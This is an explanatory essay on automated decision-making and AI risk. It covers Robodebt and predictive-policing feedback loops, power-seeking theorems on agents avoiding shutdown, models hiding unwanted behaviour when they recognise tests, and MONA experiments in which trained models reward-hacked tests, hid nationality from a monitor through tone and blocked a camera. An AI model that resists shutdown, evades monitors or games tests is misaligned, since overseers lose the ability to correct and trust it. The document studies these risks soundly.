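A prediction that determines which outcomes people observe can distort the data without changing the outcomes themselves. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines programs that use past records to decide where the police should patrol. Officers find crimes only where they go, and their findings become the next day's records.

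The model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day the program draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the program adds another ball of that colour. Each colour's share of the balls is therefore both the program's estimate of that area's share of crime and the chance that the officer is sent there.

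Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in area A and on 11% of days in area B. B should then get about 52% of patrols if they are to match the crime rates. But if B already has 60% of the balls, its expected share of new records is

(0.60 × 0.11) / (0.60 × 0.11 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 62%.

The new records raise B's share, which sends more patrols there and raises the share further. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the shares settle at a random level that depends on the early records, and the program does not detect that the rates are equal.

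Another test of the model used figures from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents, and took estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. By those estimates, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first area, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, the share of patrols sent to each area varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

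The proposed remedy changes the data that the prediction program receives and leaves the program itself unchanged. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, then 90% of the crimes that patrols discover in A are discarded before they reach the program, but only 10% of those discovered in B. Areas with equal crime rates then add equal numbers of new records, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the right shares. However, it works only if discovered and reported crimes reflect the true rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports do not. Their results also come from a model and simulations, so they show how a runaway loop can arise but not how often it has happened in real cities. Choosing patrols at random would also avoid the loop, but it would make no use of the program's predictions.

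### Robodebt

The loops above all involve systems that learn. Australia's Robodebt scheme is closer to a test of directness alone. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used an automated system to recover welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. A Deloitte partner who examined the system for the later Royal Commission, a public inquiry, found no artificial intelligence in it, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a 'red flag' for watchdog* (2023). It was fairly basic automation that could not learn from its mistakes and did not plan. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of it as an "extremely rigid" set of business rules.

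A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The system followed simple rules. It divided the year's earnings equally among the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and treated any excess benefit as a debt.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. The system would count A$500 of income in every fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$175 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,275 in all, even though the person owed nothing.

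Officials had compared the same two sets of figures for years before Robodebt. According to the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a mismatch used to be only a reason to look more closely. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for more precise figures. Under Robodebt, the recipients had to disprove the debt. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed the annual total, the system averaged their income and issued a debt.

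In principle this gave recipients a kind of veto, but many had no real chance to use it. Some had moved house, and others no longer had payslips from up to five years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people of them.

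According to the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment approving a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. People also told the court of severe anxiety, suicidal thoughts and, in some cases, the suicide of a relative.

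Robodebt shows that a system can do great harm without learning, planning or choosing its own methods. It is weaker evidence that removing people caused the harm, because the government also reversed the burden of proof, extended the reviews over several past years and relied on averaging far more than before, all at the same time. The 2015 trials included a manual version in which staff used the tax figures to raise debts when recipients did not respond. Staff who had to apply a faulty rule would have made the same mistake, only more slowly. The Commission nevertheless considered the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

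Directness made the error far more damaging without making the system any less predictable. The failure was foreseeable, since in 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful and a policy adviser warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. By January 2017 newspapers had reported many examples. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the system but defended it instead, and it continued for almost three more years.

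A smaller case shows how an automatic system can become unlawful if it isn't updated when the law changes. In 2022, the Australian parliament required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling their benefit for repeatedly missing obligations such as appointments. The computer system kept cancelling benefits automatically, and the Ombudsman reports that this affected 964 people before the head of the department paused such cancellations in July 2024. The agencies' own quality checks had not found the error. Another 45 people lost their benefits automatically after that decision, under a different provision.

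### Approval in name only

Many human checks do little in practice, despite their apparent value. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. Chan and colleagues cite research by Robinette and others which found that people in an emergency would follow a robot into further danger, apparently because they assumed its designers were competent. The doctors in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues did little better than chance at correcting the biased risk score, although they could consult information the model lacked.

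Even a careful programmer may stop reading an agent's commands properly. If one in every 1,000 commands is harmful, and reading a command properly takes 20 seconds, the programmer has to read for more than five and a half hours, on average, to catch one. Almost every command they read in that time will be harmless, so reading will seem unnecessary. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because the remaining errors become rarer and probably harder to recognise.

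Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) takes the criticism further. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. In his view, the policies can therefore do harm by making it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm. He would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate in the first place and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

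Users of coding agents seem to find constantly approving actions a poor use of their time. In Anthropic's data, experienced Claude Code users relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often. They had largely switched from approving actions beforehand to stopping the ones they objected to. That may be sensible when the agent is editing files that the programmer can restore, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a live database in half a second.

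Green's argument seems strongest against policies that require a human reviewer without any check on whether the review works. In the benefits office, a reviewer who caught 20% of errors made matters worse, while one who caught 70% saved money. So a nominal check is a reason to measure the catch rate, and perhaps to change or abandon the system, but it doesn't show that all review is useless.

### Making review work

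An organisation can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in the work under review and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 out of 100, nobody should call them a safeguard. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody has foreseen the most serious failures.

Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer could ask an employer what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. An officer who saw only the averaged income could have checked the arithmetic, found it correct and approved a false debt. Similarly, a programmer learns more from running independent tests than from reading an agent's explanation of why its change is safe.

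People have limited attention, so it makes sense to require their approval only for actions they can't undo. If only 0.8% of an agent's commands were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a programmer would have to approve 8 in every 1,000 and could spend several minutes on each. This depends on recognising the dangerous commands beforehand. Limiting how fast a system acts, or how many actions it takes, helps with the ones nobody recognises. If Robodebt had sent 200 notices a week until staff had investigated the first complaints, the same rule would have affected far fewer people.

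Finally, someone must be able to act on what the review finds. Robodebt's recipients often knew that their debts were wrong, but the notices did not explain how the system had calculated them. iTnews reports that the Commission recommended a clear way to have such decisions reviewed, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules so that independent experts could examine them. An expert who had seen the averaging rule could have found the flaw before the government sent any notices.

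## Long-term planning: distant rewards and the limits of testing

Robodebt calculated each debt separately, without planning ahead. A system that does plan can accept a worse result now to get a better one later, so an observer who sees only its early steps may misjudge what it is doing.

Chan and colleagues define long-term planning to also include making predictions over a long horizon, so a climate model would count to some degree even though it doesn't choose actions. The narrower property that makes a system harder to control is choosing actions that depend on one another to achieve results many steps later.

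### Planning in training, in search and in long tasks

Training alone can make a system far-sighted. Suppose a news recommender learned from rewards that arrived weeks after its choices. Its finished policy may just score each article with a formula, without ever considering the future, because training has already built the later rewards into the scores.

Other systems search while they run. A chess engine compares many possible sequences of moves and picks the one that leads to the best position. Tree of Thoughts is an attempt to get something similar from language models by prompting them to propose several next steps, assess them and continue from the most promising. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that this did not improve planning. The models imitated a search without the systematic exploration of possible states that makes a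 dedicated planner reliable. The result applies only to the commercial models in the study, and models trained for long reasoning may behave differently.

Keeping a long task going is another distinct ability, which METR's time horizon roughly measures. A coding agent that works for hours has to remember what it has done and recover from its mistakes. But it may not need to look far ahead, because it can sometimes get through a hundred steps by choosing a sensible next one each time.

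A system trained only on short-term objectives may still plan further ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that language models trained only to predict the next word still write coherent paragraphs. Knowing what a system's training rewarded is therefore not enough to be certain how far ahead it plans.

### The discount factor

In reinforcement learning, designers usually set how much the future counts with a single number, the discount factor γ. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, training tries to maximise

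r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward ten steps away counts for about 0.001 of its value if γ is 0.5, 0.35 if γ is 0.9 and 0.90 if γ is 0.99. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts and the system is myopic. If the reward is 1 at every step, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Engineers often use this figure as a rough measure of how far into the future rewards matter in training.

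Imagine a recommender with two strategies. It can show a reader the kind of content they already like, which earns 1 click per step. Or it can show them something else until their taste changes, which earns 0.5 clicks per step for the first five steps and 1.5 per step from then on. The discounted totals are

familiar content: 1/(1 − γ),

changing the taste: (0.5 + γ⁵)/(1 − γ).

Changing the taste is therefore the better strategy if γ⁵ is greater than 0.5, which means that γ has to exceed about 0.87.

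| Discount factor | Total for familiar content | Total for changing the taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.14 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 145 |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.85 to 0.90 changes the best policy from serving the reader's taste to altering it, even though the objective is still clicks and the data and model are the same. An engineer might regard this change as routine tuning. The value of γ at which altering the taste becomes the best policy also depends on how long the taste takes to change. If it took 50 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.986.

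How far ahead a system plans depends on the length of a step as well as the discount factor, so it is hard to judge from the discount factor alone. If a step is one article and the reader sees 20 articles a day, a discount factor of 0.99 makes a click at the same time tomorrow worth about 0.82 of a click now. If a step is a whole day, the same click is worth 0.99.

The threshold only marks the point above which the strategy earns more reward. A recommender above it still has to discover the strategy by chance in training and connect the later clicks with its earlier choices. The reader's taste may drift even below the threshold, as a side effect of what the recommender shows.

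### The argument for instrumental goals

Changing the reader's taste is an instrumental goal for this recommender, because the change is useful only as a way to get more clicks. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, and Nick Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". The argument can be set out in five steps.

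1. The system chooses its actions for the sake of some later result.
2. Continuing to operate, keeping its present goal, improving its abilities and having more resources would each help it to achieve a wide range of results.
3. The system has some way of securing these things and can work out that it does.
4. Securing them costs less, by the standard of its own goal, than it gains.
5. So the system will probably try to secure them, whatever result it is pursuing.

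If the argument works, someone who did not know a system's goal could still predict that it would avoid being switched off. But this behaviour would make the system harder to control, since people control a system largely by stopping it and correcting it.

Planning matters here because resources and continued operation seldom benefit a system immediately. A myopic system has no reason to give up anything now to be running next week. The argument that a system will seek resources and try to keep running also fails for a superhuman chess engine, which looks far ahead but only within the game.

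### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function R assigns each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They ask which choices are optimal for most reward functions, rather than for one particular R.

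They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy achieves from s under a given reward function, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an amount per step.

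Suppose an agent can either turn itself off permanently or enter a corridor that leads to two rooms, and it can stay in either room. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent turns itself off, it receives an average of 1/2 per step. From the corridor, it can choose the room with the higher reward, which averages 2/3 per step, so the agent has more power in the corridor than when it is off.

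The main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a γ of 1. For such an agent, only the states it ends up in matter. Let D and D′ be two sets of possible long-run outcomes that don't overlap with the other outcomes. If D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping the labels of some states would turn D′ into part of D, then

P(D is optimal) ≥ P(D′ is optimal), for most reward functions.

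Here, "most" means that, for any reward function or probability distribution over reward functions, reassigning the rewards among the states in every possible way produces at least as many versions that favour D as versions that favour D′.

In the example, let D′ be the off state and D the two rooms. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. The off state has the highest reward in two of the six, and a room has it in the other four. With 1,000 rooms, switching off would be best in only 1 of every 1,001 assignments.

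A myopic agent, with γ close to 0, would compare only the off state with the corridor. Each would be better in half of all cases, however many rooms lay beyond the corridor. Turner and colleagues also prove a version of their result for every discount factor, but it requires a stricter kind of symmetry between the options.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most ways of distributing rewards over these outcomes, even though few of those reward schemes resemble the game's actual score. They conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". They also conjecture that optimal agents with a γ near 1 tend to accumulate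 resources at the expense of others.

The word "tend" describes a count of reward functions, not how often any one agent does something. For example, a designer who gives the off state the highest reward gets an agent that switches itself off every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking. They add that they do not yet know formally when gaining power for oneself means taking it from others.

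### Objections and replies

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. If a system's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources would just delay the delivery. Some people reply that such detours would have very little downside for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes we know the desires that the argument is supposed to leave open.

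Gallow then imagines an agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices rationality alone would make more likely than chance. He finds tendencies to leave less to chance, to preserve one's own desires and to keep more choices open for later, but no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The tendency to keep choices open fits the corridor example, where switching off leaves nothing to choose. But surviving does not always keep choices open, since a machine in a sealed vault might run for centuries with almost nothing to decide.

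*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that rational agents must preserve their goals. It argues that once an agent gives up a goal, it no longer has that goal to frustrate. This seems more convincing for an agent that changes its mind than for one that expects its developers to retrain it tomorrow. The second agent still has its old goal today, and preventing the retraining may help achieve it.

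Other critics accept that power is attractive to many agents but doubt that this helps much in predicting their behaviour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations none of the options clearly gives more power than the others. An agent choosing between more money and better information, for instance, may gain some abilities and forgo others either way. Predictions that an agent will seek power are likely to be more reliable, the paper argues, if the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne question how strong the drive for power would be, since states seek power too but don't necessarily obliterate their competitors, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

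The most important practical objection is that real systems aren't optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies may have little bearing on the policies that training produces. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the right, which was not the best policy for its reward once the coin had moved.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that a decision-maker doesn't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. It only has to be "retargetable", which means that changing some parameter can redirect its choice from one outcome to another. One of the paper's examples is a rule that picks A if a parameter is 1 and B if it is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The rule optimises nothing, but it picks B for five of the six values. In general, retargetable decision-makers choose from the larger set of outcomes for more of their parameter values. The result doesn't apply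 to a rule that always picks A, because changing the parameter never changes its choice.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) addresses training with reasoning similar to the earlier account of underspecification. Suppose an agent never met a shutdown option during training. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and some other unvisited state would not change its training record, so we cannot tell from the record which of the two it learned to prefer. An agent can collect the reward for a state each time it returns there, but it can collect the reward for shutdown only once. With a high enough discount factor, more of the reward functions that fit the record will therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

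This reply explains better than the original theorem why a record of good behaviour in training might mislead. But it still involves counting possible reward functions, and training doesn't choose among them evenly. In CoinRun, training favoured "go right" over "get the coin" nearly every time, although both goals fitted the training record. Forecasting how a system will respond to shutdown would require knowing which goals training favours, and nobody can yet say much about that. The theorems therefore seem to be a good reason to test how a planning system responds to shutdown, but they offer little basis for estimating how likely it is to resist.

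### Why tests say less about planners

Systems that plan ahead are harder to test than myopic ones. If testers watch the imaginary recommender for five steps, the strategy of changing the reader's taste earns 2.5 clicks, while showing familiar content earns 5. They would probably conclude that the strategy was bad at getting clicks. The totals become equal only after ten steps, by which time the reader's taste has already changed. A longer test would reveal the strategy, but only by letting it change the tastes of the people in the test.

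Planners also give testers far more to examine, because testers have to judge sequences of actions rather than single ones. With three possible actions at each step, there are almost 3.5 billion sequences of 20 actions. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent's early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones, for example if it writes the tests that its own work will have to pass.

Some tests are too dangerous to run properly. To find out whether a system would take control of critical infrastructure if it could, testers would have to give it a real opportunity or a convincing imitation. *Position* (2025), which argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, points out that a real test could cause irreversible harm, while in an artificial one the agent may notice that it is being tested and behave harmlessly.

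*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy that plans towards unwanted goals might behave as people prefer for as long as it predicts that they would penalise anything else. This behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the goals behind it. Once the policy detected that training was over, it would pursue those goals more openly.

The discount factor, γ, also affects whether a system gains by hiding unwanted behaviour during a test. Suppose an unwanted action earns a system 1 point per step. If it takes the action during a test, developers notice and correct it, so it earns 1 point in total. If it waits until the test ends ten steps later, it earns 1 point per step from then on. With a γ of 0.9, waiting is worth about 3.5 points. With a γ of 0.8, waiting is worth only about 0.54 points, so the system does better to misbehave at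 once, during the test.

This calculation assumes that the system's goal extends beyond the test. Training on separate tasks doesn't reward anything that happens after each task ends, so a system that cared only about the reward for its present task would have no reason to wait. *The Alignment Problem* argues that very capable policies will probably develop broader goals. If they don't, the worry about strategic good behaviour is much weaker, though the problem of delayed effects remains.

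The system also has to recognise the test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. There is good evidence that language models often can. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), earlier research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when shown transcripts of tests of its alignment, could often identify both the test and its precise purpose. Anthropic also reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task.

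It is harder to say how well a given model recognises tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a common way to measure this, using transcripts of ordinary use and of the tests that leading developers now run. It confirmed that leading models can often recognise tests, but it also revealed two biases in earlier measurements. The choice of model that produced the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results, enough to change which models ranked as most aware. The same question could also produce a high score in one model and a score near chance in another, so a low score may mean only that the researchers asked in the wrong way.

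The
 important quantity for a regulator is the difference between how often a model suspects a test during tests and how often it does so in real use. For example, a model might do something harmful in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests but also mistakes 20% of real cases for tests, it will do harm in 2% of tests and 8% of real cases. If it instead suspected a test half the time in both settings, both rates would be 5%, and testing would accurately measure how often it does harm in real use, despite its frequent suspicion.

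A model may identify a scenario as a likely test and still behave as it would have otherwise. Measurements of test awareness therefore give an upper limit on how many models behave differently because they are being tested, and the actual number may be lower.

### A proposal to prohibit some planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) concludes that if tests can't establish that a "long-term planning agent" is safe, regulators might have to act before anyone builds it. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about reinforcement-learning systems that plan over long horizons far better than people do. If people tell such a system to maximise its reward but may later withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it can. They extend the point to other long-term planners, and think tests are unlikely to reveal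 these tendencies in sufficiently capable systems.

Cohen and colleagues propose that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict government control of the resources needed to build such agents. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Cohen worked, says it is unclear how anyone could find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it the chance to do so.

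*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided, objects that the proposal misunderstands reinforcement learning. A reward only makes the behaviour that led to it more likely, so a system trained this way need not value rewards or look for new ways to get them, any more than a thermostat values warmth. Engineers could build a system that deliberately sought reward, but the post argues that this would not make it do its job better and might make it do worse.

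The CoinRun agent showed no sign of pursuing reward for its own sake, which partly supports this objection. But much of the concern remains, because training that reinforces whatever leads to high reward can also reinforce deceiving the people who give the reward, whether or not the system values reward for its own sake.

Gallow would disagree with Cohen and colleagues for a different reason. He thinks the dangers of AI are hard to identify "from the armchair" and that understanding them takes more careful empirical work, whereas Cohen and colleagues think experiments on the most dangerous systems would be misleading. Both could be right about different systems, because experiments on weaker planners are safe and informative but may not show what much stronger ones will do.

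A ban would also need a workable boundary. Many developers now sell agents that carry out long tasks, and any definition of "sufficiently capable" would have to identify the dangerous ones without relying on the tests that Cohen and colleagues distrust. One way is to control resources such as computing power. *Position* considers thresholds on computing power insufficient and proposes looking instead at how far a system can operate on its own.

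### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest changing the training instead of prohibiting the system. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything it makes possible later. In their method, MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), an action gets credit only for

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement, made without waiting for the outcome, of how useful the action is likely to be later. The overseer can be a person or another model. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

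In the recommender example, familiar content gets 1 click now and unfamiliar content gets 0.5, so a policy trained only on immediate clicks would keep showing familiar content. If an editor thinks wider reading is good for people and gives unfamiliar articles an approval score of 0.6, the articles' total reward rises to 1.1 and the recommender will show them. If the reader's taste then changes, it is because an editor foresaw that result and wanted it.

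The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system must take at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same feedback.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. For example, a program meant to detect prime numbers could be tested only on primes, so a program that always answered "yes" would pass. The model's measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower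 but the programs were better. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because otherwise it was too good at the task for training to improve it much. They believe this instruction affected what it learned.

The loan environment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model first rewrote an invented loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. By design, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass the nationality on through its tone. It wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned of very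 little disposable income for an otherwise identical English applicant. Its decisions were more accurate than the permitted information allowed, and became much less accurate when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA decided about as accurately as possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its accuracy.

The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce hidden messages, but it is weak evidence that monitoring causes them. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

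The remaining environment was a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The episode was meant to end when the camera detected the first block going in. By first pushing a block in front of the camera, an agent could get both blocks into the hole, which was worthwhile if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents optimised over a long enough horizon learned to do this, but the agent trained with MONA did not. When the approval was less accurate, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

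The overseer has to base approval on a forecast of an action's results, not on the results themselves. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and based the approval on the copy's decision. The hidden messages came back, because the model learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy. An overseer who waits to see whether an action works will reward any action that does, including those they would have rejected if they had understood them.

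The drawback of MONA is that a system trained with it doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues think such a system would have found it difficult or impossible to discover AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move. In Go, where the objective has no errors to exploit, this limitation would bring no benefit. In other tasks, a baffling plan that scores well may be brilliant or may be reward hacking, and MONA gives up the brilliant plans to avoid the reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think better monitoring is enough for those. They present it as preparation for much more capable systems.

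MONA also doesn't prevent several kinds of failure. In the programming task, the model could still cheat in a single step by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. A system still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. And a model with unwanted habits from earlier training may act on them even if MONA doesn't reward them.

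Designers who use the method must decide how much counts as one step. If the step is too large, a whole hack may fit inside it, and if it is too small, the overseer has to judge an enormous number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a coding agent, that might be one edit to one file.

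## Recommender systems: how the time horizon changes what is learned

With a high enough discount factor, the imaginary recommender described above got more clicks by changing a reader's taste than by catering to it. Researchers have used simulations to test whether training produces such strategies.

### Predicting readers or changing them

Suppose a recommender's score is the share of clicks it predicts correctly. One reader clicks on politics 60% of the time and on sport 40%, so a recommender that always predicts politics scores 60%. It could raise its score to 80% either by learning that she reads sport at weekends or by showing her so much politics that she comes to choose it 80% of the time.

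A recommender can improve its score by losing readers. If it predicts half of its readers correctly 90% of the time and the other half 60%, its average is 75%. If the less predictable half gets bored and leaves, the average rises to 90%, although no prediction has improved.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies distribution shifts that an algorithm causes through its own output, as performative predictions do. Such shifts can be desirable. For example, a collision alarm is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts, and this changes its own data. The shifts are a problem when designers want a system to score well by predicting people, but it can score just as well by changing them.

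Krueger and colleagues separate three things people might mean when they say a system has an incentive for a behaviour. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

A recommender trained only on the next click would become more accurate if unpredictable readers left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. This incentive is hidden because training gives an action no credit for its later effects. If engineers switch to a training method that gives such credit, they reveal the incentive, though the recommender may still be too weak to learn which articles drive people away.

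Designers who see no manipulation therefore can't tell whether the incentive to manipulate is absent, hidden or just not yet pursued. A larger model or a new training method should make no difference if the incentive is absent, but if it is only hidden, such a seemingly routine change could cause the system to start manipulating users.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. The tests are so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

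In one example, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. If that variance were 1, giving a deliberately bad prediction would reduce the expected squared error by about 0.75 per step overall.

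The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

| | Cooperated last time | Defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation is the better policy if the discount factor is above 0.5. The researchers set it to 0, so an agent as myopic as they intended should defect. In this test, cooperation is the unwanted behaviour, because it shows that the agent gives up immediate reward for later reward.

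Learners trained in the ordinary way, by small adjustments that improve the current step, almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers use to find good settings. It trains several learners in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. It compared the learners by their error or reward on the latest step, so the objective was unchanged. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests.

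To see why, suppose one learner in the population always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and another always defects. On the latest step, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets −0.5, because each faces the consequences of its own previous move. The outer loop copies the cooperator, even though the cooperator would have got a higher immediate reward at every step by defecting. Ordinary training keeps pushing each learner towards defection, but selection can have a stronger effect.

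Even without an outer loop, setting the discount factor to 0 evidently does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, under these conditions. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. A learner that seldom changes its move mostly cooperates after having cooperated, which gives a reward of 0, and mostly defects after having defected, which gives −0.5. It can therefore estimate that cooperation is about as good as defection.

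To reduce the unwanted behaviour, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner takes the cooperator's place, so selection no longer favours learners that cooperate. This brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although with ten learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

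### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple model of a news feed. At each step, a user of a certain type arrives, the recommender chooses which kind of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on an article. Seeing a kind of article at the top always increases that type of user's interest in it. Users return more often if the top article interests them and less often if it does not.

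Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner. Their users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. One type of user typically came to dominate the platform within a few hundred steps.

A recommender that learns faster might cause more change because it is more accurate, so the paper also compares recommenders of equal accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, those with population-based training caused larger shifts than the others, but below that level they caused smaller ones. A developer who tested only an early, weak version would have concluded that population-based training made the feed safer.

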